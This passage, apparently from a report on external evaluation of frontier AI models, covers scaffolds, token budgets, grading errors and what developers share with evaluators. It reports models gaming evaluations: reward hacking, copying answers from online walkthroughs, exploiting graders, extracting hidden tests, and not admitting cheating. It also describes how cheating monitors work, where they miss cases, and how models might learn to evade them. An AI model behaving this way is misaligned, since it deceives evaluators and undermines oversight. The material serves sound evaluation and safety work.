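Changing the scaffold can also change which model looks better. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, three sizes of GPT-5.4 worked on a set of software problems. With a scaffold that offered only a command line, the full model scored 50.5%, mini 38.3% and nano 37.4%. With Codex as the scaffold, they scored 54.7%, 50.7% and 52.1%, so nano overtook mini and both came within four points of the full model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a similar example from the same benchmark, where Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

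In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that involve web research, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. GPT-5.5's gap was six points on the harder questions and four on the easier ones. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions Anthropic's most capable model had the largest gap.

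Starace calculated the 28-point gap after excluding attempts ruined by a software fault. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organise the work.

METR found no advantage for the developers' scaffolds on its own software tasks. It compared Claude Code with ReAct using Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. To see how much the results depended on chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although the tests had no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed a plan to the end after it had turned out badly. METR notes that people mostly use these products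 interactively, unlike in its tests.

Moving Opus 4.5 to Claude Code nearly doubled its score in one comparison and made no difference in the other. A plausible explanation is that CORE-Agent suited Opus 4.5 badly and ReAct didn't, though the two comparisons also used different tasks. If so, evaluators can sometimes do without the developer's scaffold, but they need a way to notice when their own is holding a model back. METR tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before running the main test.

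### What a common scaffold can and cannot show

If two teams test two models in different scaffolds, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models. Using one scaffold for both removes this problem, but that scaffold may suit one model better than the other. Opus 4.5's best score was 27 points higher than Opus 4.1's, yet it scored nine points lower than Opus 4.1 when both ran in CORE-Agent.

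Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used about 31,000 attempts from 22 benchmarks to study how often the choice of scaffold affects model rankings. They calculated an "inter-scaffold reliability", which is close to 1 if two scaffolds rank the same models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings have little in common. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks.

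Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem. With a very large number of tasks, their formula for the reliability of a model ranking becomes:

reliability = M ÷ (M + S ÷ n)

M is the variance in performance from lasting differences between models. S is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are equal, a ranking from one scaffold can't have a reliability above 0.5, however many tasks it is based on. With four scaffolds, the limit rises to 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. The estimates of S are rough, since six of the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues took from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had results from only two scaffolds.

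OpenAI recommends that evaluators comparing models use the same scaffold, or the same small set of scaffolds, for all of them. To estimate what one model can do, it recommends the strongest set-up that a capable user could plausibly have. OpenAI suggests its open-source scaffold, Codex, as a fixed scaffold for comparing coding agents. However, the GPT-5.4 results show that OpenAI's models do better in Codex than in a plain scaffold, so using it may give them an advantage over other companies' models.

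### Why a score that is still rising is a lower bound

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use in an attempt. According to OpenAI, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised this limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit.

A model's score with a budget of 100 million tokens should be a lower bound on its score with a larger budget, since the model can stop early. If the score stopped rising well before the limit, it is probably close to the best the model can do in that scaffold. If it was still rising at the limit, the test doesn't show how much higher it would go.

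AISI and the security company Irregular studied how token limits affect results on cyber tasks, using models released up to November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. AISI used compaction in these tests and says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

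The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. If a developer's danger threshold were 20%, the model would be below it with 2 million tokens and above it with 50 million. Doubling the budget again to 100 million would raise the success rate to about 35% if the pattern continued, though it can't continue forever.

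With the 50-million-token limit, a single attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. But at $10 each, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000 for each model evaluated.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a later model, reports that its performance was also still rising when it reached AISI's limits of 50 million tokens on narrow cyber tasks and 100 million on cyber ranges. This pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, METR's estimate barely changed. OpenAI expects extra computing to help most where success is easy to verify, as it is in many cyber tasks.

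A fixed budget has the same advantages and drawbacks as a common scaffold. To track progress over time, AISI gives each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow cyber tasks. This makes the results comparable, but they may not show the models' best performance.

### Repeated attempts and the cost of a success

An attacker can keep trying until something works, so a low success rate is not necessarily reassuring. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task, and each attempt costs $20. The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. On average, the attacker will need ten attempts to succeed, which will cost $200. In general, n independent attempts with success rate p succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by p.

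GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's cyber ranges, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If each attempt cost $20, the average cost per success could be anywhere from about $45 to $8,000.

Some tests build repeated attempts into the score. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios (93%), but this doesn't mean that it succeeds in 93% of its attempts. Under this rule, a model with a 10% chance of success per trial would pass a scenario 81% of the time.

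The benefit of further attempts also depends on whether the model has some chance on every task. An average success rate of 10% across a test could mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case further attempts achieve nothing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. A real attacker also has to recognise when an attempt has worked, and a failed attempt might alert the target, whereas AISI's company network had no active defenders.

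Irregular has proposed cost per success as a way to choose a budget. Suppose an evaluator spends $5, $20 or $80 per attempt and finds success rates of 1%, 10% and 20%. A success then costs $500, $200 or $400. With the smallest budget, most attempts end before the model can finish. With the largest, the evaluator pays for many attempts that went wrong early and never recovered. AISI and Irregular both saw cost per success fall and then rise as the budget grew. The $20 budget gives the lowest cost per success, but an evaluator who stops there would report half the success rate that the model reaches at $80.

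Cost per success can also show progress that a pass mark would miss. On Irregular's tests of long cyberattacks, the success rate rose from 9% of attempts with GPT-5.4 to 26% with GPT-5.5, and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7.

### When the grader is wrong

Too small a budget makes a model look weaker than it is, but a grading mistake can push the score in either direction. Opus 4.5 scored only 78% on CORE-Bench, partly because the automatic grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences and answers based on a reasonable reading of an unclear question. The score rose to 95% after the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team corrected these errors by hand and removed a task whose data was no longer online. Nobody had noticed most of the errors when the best agents scored around 20%, because few of them got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject.

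METR had the opposite problem with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's account of the evaluation, METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, exploiting a flaw in the test to get credit without doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long it can work. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do them. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable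 with its current tasks.

A modest change in the success rate can greatly change a model's time horizon, the task length at which it has even odds of success. Suppose a model has a 13-hour horizon and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. If reviewers reject a third of its successes on 13-hour tasks, its success rate at that length falls from one half to one third. The odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, which halves the estimated horizon to 6.5 hours.

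Counting every exploit as a failure is cautious, but it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on the scoring rule, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Evaluators who have time could get better evidence by fixing the flaw that allowed the exploit and running the task again.

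### Searching transcripts for cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published a detailed account of how it looks for cheating by models (Hamin and Edelman, 2025). It describes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer. For instance, GPT-5 downloaded an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge and copied the flag from it. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a specific software flaw, but instead sent it endless random data until the server stopped responding.

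CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it used language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the process:

1. CAISI writes a list of the ways a model might cheat on a particular test, with examples of what does and doesn't count.
2. Three reviewer models each receive this list, the full transcript, the original score and the intended solution.
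3. Each reviewer reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages.
4. The software averages the confidence scores and flags the transcript if the average is at least 5.

If the reviewers gave scores of 8, 6 and 1, the average would be 5 and the software would flag the transcript. Scores of 9, 3 and 1 would average 4.3, and the software wouldn't flag it, even if the first reviewer was right. Averaging reduces false alarms from a single reviewer, but it can miss cheating that only one reviewer recognises. CAISI had people check every case of successful cheating that it reported, and warns that the software may have missed others.

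Without the intended solutions, the reviewers often mistook an ordinary solution for a shortcut, especially in hacking challenges, where designers hide flags in many ways. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, then having people go through the results and tighten the rules.

CAISI found that cheating produced at least 0.3% of the results on the Cybench hacking challenges and at least 4.8% on its version of CVE-Bench, where models exploit known software flaws. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. CAISI then closed some loopholes by taking its coding tests offline and limiting its cyber tests to software downloads and approved websites. It also changed the CVE-Bench instructions to state that crashing a server by some other method counts as a failure. Before discarding a result from a dangerous-capability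 test, it would make sense to check whether the shortcut would also work outside the test, because an attacker who wants a server offline can use any method that works.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that more recent models still try to cheat. Every model AISI checked did so in some of its cyber tests, although more capable models didn't consistently do so more often. AISI uses an automated monitor to detect cheating, and also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. Asking the models could not replace these checks, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

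Reasoning traces can help reviewers understand why a model took a shortcut, but models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

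## Which elicitation and grading tools developers share, and which they should

An outside evaluator may have only a couple of weeks to find a scaffold, a budget and a grader that suit a new model. The developer already has all three from its own testing. Sharing them would save time and prevent some falsely low scores, but evaluators who rely on the developer's tools may repeat its mistakes.

### What a developer builds for its own tests

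Suppose an evaluator has ten days to find out whether a model can break into a simulated company network. Most of what the developer built for its own tests would help:

- Agent scaffold: the evaluator could start running attempts on the first day instead of writing and debugging a control loop.
- Prompting guidance: notes on which instructions work, such as whether the model does better when it knows how many tokens it has left.
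- Recommended settings and budgets: how much reasoning to allow, and the token limit at which scores stopped rising in the developer's tests.
- Fine-tuning recipes and data: how many examples to use, how many passes to make through them, and example answers to train on.
- Task-specific tools: a network scanner or a debugger that the model can operate reliably.
- Graders and rubrics: the programs and marking instructions that decide whether an attempt succeeded.
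- Transcript-review tools: software that searches attempts for cheating, refusals and broken tasks.
- Internal results: scores to compare with the evaluator's own. If the developer got 60% on a test and the evaluator gets 20%, something is probably wrong with the evaluator's set-up.

### Which failures better tools can fix

In 2024 METR published guidelines to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without doing all of that work themselves. The method depends on sorting failures into three kinds.

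"Spurious" failures are easy to fix and are weak evidence about capability. For example, the scaffold might cut off part of the instructions, or the model might wait for approval from a user who isn't there. METR also counts refusals as spurious. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. In a "tradeoff", a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less could cause errors on other tasks.

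Evaluators first try to fix all three kinds of failure (real failures, spurious failures and tradeoffs) on a set of practice tasks. On the test tasks, they correct spurious failures but leave real ones alone. They can either correct tradeoffs on the test tasks too, or fix what they can on the practice tasks and accept the tradeoffs that remain.

Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 test tasks, and reviewers find that the scaffold cut off the instructions in 12 of the failed attempts. The evaluators repair the scaffold and rerun those 12 tasks. The model passes seven, which raises its score to 47%. METR also lets evaluators skip the rerun and count all 12 as successes, which would give 52%. This is quicker but may overstate what the model can do.

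METR's guidelines also guard against a developer that wants a low score. Evaluators should use the best-performing version of the model and scaffold. If their choices of which runs to exclude or repeat significantly lower the total, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to do so. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

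A developer's tools should help most with spurious failures and tradeoffs, since the developer has probably seen the model make these mistakes repeatedly. METR recognised that poor tools can also cause failures that look real, so the developer's tools may remove some of those too.

### Did companies have anything worth sharing?

METR supplied some basic agents with its guidelines but expected companies to have "significantly better agents", with better browsing, image use and management of long tasks. If they did, an outsider using METR's agents would have underestimated what the companies' models could do.

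Later in 2024, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, saw little sign of this advantage in the companies' own safety tests. He accepted that they might keep elicitation techniques secret for commercial reasons, but thought the question was moot because their elicitation looked "quite basic". One of his examples was Meta's cybersecurity tests, CyberSecEval 2, which involved no elicitation. Google researchers used basic techniques to raise scores on one class of these tests from 5% to 100%. Meta acknowledged this in the next version but still did no elicitation.

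METR and Stein-Perlman could both have been right, since METR was describing what companies could build and Stein-Perlman was describing what they reported using. Stein-Perlman didn't think companies had a duty to share their scaffolds, but he wanted a company with a secret scaffold to show that it worked. The company could do this by running the same model in the best open scaffold, or by testing its own scaffold on a well-known benchmark such as SWE-bench, where outsiders could compare the scores.

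Since then, companies have released powerful scaffolds as products, including Claude Code and Codex, so anyone can now use much of what METR expected the companies to have. But the companies' own safety tests may still use weaker tools than their products do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which covers tests of Claude Opus 4, argues that companies often underestimate their models and sometimes leave out crucial tools. An evaluator might therefore get better results with the scaffold a company gives its customers than with the one it used for its safety tests.

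### What the companies share

In May 2026, OpenAI said it was giving evaluators specific guidance on "maximum elicitation", meaning how to get the strongest credible performance within a set budget. It asks evaluators who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, as a "common floor", because users are likely to work with the model that way. It also provides reasoning traces where evaluators need them to look for deception, sandbagging or evaluation awareness. METR and Apollo Research have used these traces since GPT-5.

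Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows what evaluators can learn from traces as well as answers. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. It may have answered honestly partly because it recognised the test.

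OpenAI supplied a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors" for METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR didn't publish a separate score for Sol in Codex, so there is no public measure of how much the guide helped.

Anthropic appears to share results more than tools. METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 used API access and a small amount of extra information from the company. For METR's September 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of its "AI R&D Intel" team. It again provided questionnaire answers and an interview for METR's November 2026 summary on Mythos 5.2. Evaluators can use Claude Code, as anyone can, but it is less clear whether Anthropic gives them written advice on setting it up for tests.

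The evidence about Google, Meta and xAI mostly concerns access to models. Google and Meta were among the four companies that gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* mentions that xAI has provided access and tokens. It is unclear whether these three companies also share scaffolds, guidance or graders with evaluators.

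Google DeepMind has published its dangerous-capability tests and resources for reproducing some of them, according to Stein-Perlman's *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an earlier list of what each company had done. He credited Anthropic with supporting the creation of tests and testing tools, and listed nothing for xAI.

### How strong is the trade-secret objection?

A scaffold that raises a model's test scores may also improve a product, and a good training recipe could help a competitor build a stronger model. Anthropic raised this kind of concern during METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That evidence was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not about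 test scaffolds, but a company could raise the same concern about sharing an unusually good scaffold.

Anthropic did let METR see the evidence, though, and only prevented it from publishing the details. A company can therefore keep a tool secret from competitors and still let evaluators use it, but readers can't check the evidence themselves. Confidential tools can also give a developer more control over what evaluators publish. METR noted that its agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, but said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

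Keeping information secret is a weak reason for developers to withhold Codex, which is open source, or advice on settings that users can already change, but a much better reason to be careful with training recipes.

### The case for and against each tool

Evaluators can't always rebuild the developer's **scaffold**, even with plenty of time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in which a model must explore unfamiliar environments and work out its own goals. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with an adapter made for OpenAI's models, as the programmer Simon Willison reported. The adapter uses compaction and preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests. An outsider could write the compaction step but couldn't preserve reasoning that OpenAI's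 interface didn't make available.

Evaluators also benefit from being able to change the scaffold's code. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used Codex to build a custom scaffold that inserted a jailbreak into the conversation and kept it there across turns. Evaluators could not do this with a scaffold they can run but not edit.

The main danger in using only the developer's scaffold is that the evaluator will miss whatever the developer missed. Suppose the developer's scaffold and the evaluator's each have a 20% chance of failing to reveal a dangerous capability. If these failures are independent, an evaluator who uses both has only a 4% chance of missing it. If the evaluator uses the developer's scaffold alone, or builds a close copy, the chance remains about 20%.

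**Prompting guidance, settings and budgets** are easy to share and reveal little. But evaluators may treat a recommended budget as sufficient when it isn't. A developer that recommends 10 million tokens per attempt should also show its scores at larger budgets.

**Fine-tuning recipes** could be especially valuable, because fine-tuning on the test task has the best record of recovering hidden capabilities but can fail with the wrong recipe. They are also the most sensitive tool to share, because they may reveal how a company trains its models, and example answers for a biological weapons test would themselves be dangerous.

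A developer can reduce these risks by doing the training on its own servers and giving the evaluator API access to the resulting model. This also protects the weights, which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes can cost tens of millions of dollars to train. But a developer that sees the evaluator's test questions could train its next model on them, so the evaluator should send separate training examples and keep the test questions private.

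Outsiders can also review a training recipe without running it. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2025 review of OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss. METR made recommendations, and OpenAI followed up on them. Such a review takes fewer resources than repeating the experiments, but reviewers can't find faults that appear only when someone runs the training.

**Task-specific tools** can be risky to share, because software that helps a model attack a practice network may also help someone attack a real one. The developer could host such tools on an isolated machine, provided evaluators can add their own. Otherwise, if the developer has left out something crucial, both the developer's and the evaluator's results will be too low.

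**Graders and rubrics** save evaluators from writing detailed marking instructions in fields where they may have few experts. They also let an evaluator check whether a developer's published score depends on generous or strict marking. But an evaluator who only runs the developer's grader will reproduce its errors. A better check would be to mark a random sample independently, without seeing the developer's marks. If the two sets of marks differ on 5 of 50 attempts, the estimated disagreement rate is 10%, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The evaluator can then review those five attempts to see which mark was wrong in each.

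A developer's **transcript-review tools** may recognise tricks that its models have used before, which would save evaluators much reading. But a model may have learned to avoid what those tools detect. METR raised this concern about monitoring at OpenAI, warning that further training could make models better at evading it rather than better behaved. Evaluators should therefore also run a review tool that the developer hasn't used in training, and read some unflagged transcripts themselves.

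**A developer's internal results** can help when an evaluator's own tests stop giving reliable estimates. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored cheating attempts. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of its estimates robust. It relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models.

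METR had a similar problem with Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Limited evidence from Anthropic supported METR's view that the model roughly followed the existing trend.

In both cases, the tested company supplied part of the evidence that its model was not unusually dangerous. METR disclosed this, and its estimate would have been worse without the information. But a conclusion that depends on the developer's scores is less independent than one based on the evaluator's own tests. Evaluators could make such scores more trustworthy by rerunning a random sample of the developer's tests, or at least by asking for the transcripts. Some of Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability are not public, although METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions that the company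 shared some of that evidence in other collaborations.

### Running both scaffolds

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by running the developer's scaffold alongside an independent one. Differences between their results can also expose faults in the test. When METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, it read transcripts from tasks where the companies' products did much worse. It found that its scoring code had caused some of the failures by rejecting correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it corrected those scores.

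The developer's scaffold won't always do better. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a contest in which AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, Kimi K3's best result on the contest's measure of progress was 52% in Prime Intellect's scaffold and 46% in its developer's. The difference may be chance, since each figure is the best of a limited number of runs, but an evaluator who assumed the developer's scaffold was best would not have compared the two.

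Reporting the higher of two scores biases the result slightly upward. Suppose two scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the higher score will be about 3 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the better scaffold on practice tasks and using it for the main test. If they also run a common scaffold on some of the test tasks, they can still compare the model with other companies' models.

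Publishing scores from both the developer's scaffold and an independent one makes it harder to choose a convenient result. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised re-running evaluations under different conditions, which they call "benchmaxxing". A company wants a high score on a product benchmark but may prefer a low one on a dangerous-capability test. An evaluator should therefore be more suspicious if the developer's scaffold gives a lower danger score than the independent one.

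OpenAI recommends that evaluators state whether a result is meant to estimate a model's capability, compare models or test safeguards. It also wants reports to describe:

- the tasks, in enough detail for readers to understand which skills they test;
- the model, its reasoning setting, scaffold, tools and safeguards;
- the limits on tokens, attempts and time, along with the cost;
- how the evaluators tried to draw out the model's best performance;
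- how they checked for cheating, refusals, sandbagging, evaluation awareness and answers in the training data, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

OpenAI allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. A developer that keeps its tools secret could still let evaluators say which tools they used and whether an independent set-up gave a similar result.

| Tool | Main benefit | Main risk | Safest way to share |
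|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffold | Fewer falsely low scores; less time spent on set-up | Shared blind spots; results that are hard to compare between companies | Provide code that evaluators can edit, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary; run an independent scaffold too |
| Prompting guidance | Quick fixes for known mistakes | Evaluators may try nothing else | Publish it, or give it to all evaluators |
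| Settings and budgets | Less trial and error | A budget that is too small | Include scores at several budgets |
| Fine-tuning recipes and data | Better chance of revealing hidden capabilities | Loss of trade secrets; leaks of dangerous examples | Train on the developer's servers; keep the evaluator's test questions private |
| Task-specific tools | The model can attempt realistic tasks | Misuse; missing tools | Host them on an isolated machine and let evaluators add others |
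| Graders and rubrics | Expert marking; a check on published scores | Repeated marking errors; answers that leak into training data | Share them privately and mark a random sample independently |
| Transcript-review tools | Faster detection of known tricks | The model may have learned to evade them | Use them with an independent tool and human review |
| Internal results | A warning that the evaluator's set-up is faulty | Conclusions that depend on the tested company | Provide transcripts and let evaluators rerun a random sample |

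## What evaluators have been given in practice

Developers have let outsiders test unreleased models since at least GPT-4, and the evaluators' reports and the companies' system cards record some of the terms of access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the published access times up to April 2026. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table combines those times with terms from the evaluators' and developers' own accounts. A dash means the term is unknown, not that the developer refused it.

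| Model and evaluator | Time | Version tested | Reasoning traces | Internals | Company information | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023): outside experts | Recruiting began about seven months before release; length of access unknown | Early checkpoints | — | — | — | — |
| o3 (April 2025): METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | — | — | — | — | No company approval needed |
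| GPT-5 (August 2025): METR | First checkpoint four weeks before release; three weeks of work | Early checkpoints | Yes | — | Answers to an "assurance checklist" | OpenAI's approval needed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025): AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week each | Early snapshot (AISI) | — | — | — | — |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026): SecureBio | Eight days | Two pre-release checkpoints; biology filter off, refusal training in place | — | — | — | SecureBio published a report |
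| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026): METR | — | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Yes | None listed | Scaffold guide, questionnaire answers, incidents, benchmark scores | OpenAI's approval needed |
| Internal models of four companies (February to March 2026): METR | One-month assessment window | Each company's most capable internal model or models | Yes | None in METR's summary | Capabilities, internal use, monitoring, pace of progress | No veto over the report; companies could withhold non-public facts |
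| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (tests published December 2026): AISI | — | Cyber safeguards off; a pre-deployment version of 6.2 | — | — | — | AISI published a report |

None of these entries includes activations or gradients, which is consistent with Charnock and colleagues' statement in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The biggest changes between 2023 and 2026 were in the supply of reasoning traces, less restricted model versions and company information.

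### How long evaluators had

The time evaluators get with models has not grown steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and seven with an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It had three weeks for GPT-5 that summer, then two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. AISI had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days for Opus 4.6 the following February.

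GPT-5 comes closest to the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model 20 weekdays later, on 7 August. But METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until the release. miclchen points out that an evaluator who receives a model seven days before launch may not have seven days to test it.

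A short window can also mean that an evaluator produces no result. Anthropic gave Apollo Research one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. If Anthropic's system card hadn't mentioned this, the public would have had no way to tell that an evaluator had looked at the model and been unable to reach a view.

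METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and Anthropic let it read an unredacted version. METR published the review on 12 March, five weeks after the model's launch. A review published after launch can take as long as it needs, but its findings come too late to affect the release decision.

### Filter off, refusals on

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays. OpenAI switched off the biology filter on its interface but left the model's refusal training in place. This arrangement worked well for some tests and badly for others.

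The refusal training made little difference on written questions. SecureBio reports that the newer of its two checkpoints refused none of the 322 questions in its Virology Capabilities Test, which is mostly about solving problems in laboratory experiments. It refused between 0% and 4.9% of the questions in three other sets. It scored 52% on the virology test, higher than every human expert who had taken it and every other model SecureBio had tested.

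Agent tasks went worse. In one set of nine tasks, the model uses specialised biology software to design a protein with possible harmful uses. The checkpoint refused so often on most of these tasks that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the remaining runs. SecureBio's experts also had trouble finding the limits of the model's knowledge, because it tended to refuse questions in the areas of virology that two of them knew best.

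After eight days with GPT-5.5, SecureBio could therefore say a good deal about what the model knew but much less about what it could carry out. A helpful-only version would have helped with the second question, and OpenAI had provided such versions before. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model when they tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

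With the filter off, SecureBio also couldn't judge the safeguards the public would face. It ran 542 prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 did, but SecureBio had tested GPT-5.4 with its filters on, so the comparison doesn't clearly show how GPT-5.5 would behave in public use. An evaluator needs an unfiltered version to measure what the model can do and a filtered version to test the public safeguards.

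### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had much more access and information when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It reports receiving the final checkpoint, the railfree version, raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up Codex and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents involving the model. METR still could not produce a time horizon that it trusted.

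The trouble was cheating. Sol exploited bugs in the tests, or used methods the tasks ruled out, more often than any public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on what it did with such attempts:

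| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | — |

Counting attempts to cheat as failures may underestimate what the model can do. METR also believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result depends partly on how METR worded its tests.

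Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that best show where the success rate drops below one half. The remaining data fit a curve that drops below one half at 13 hours about as well as one that does so far later. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. It also puts the estimate far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

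Seven months earlier, METR had estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That estimate was far more useful, probably because of the model rather than the access. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still failed enough of METR's longer tasks for METR to find its limit. For Sol, METR needed harder tasks that were also harder to cheat on, and seeing more of the model would not have provided them.

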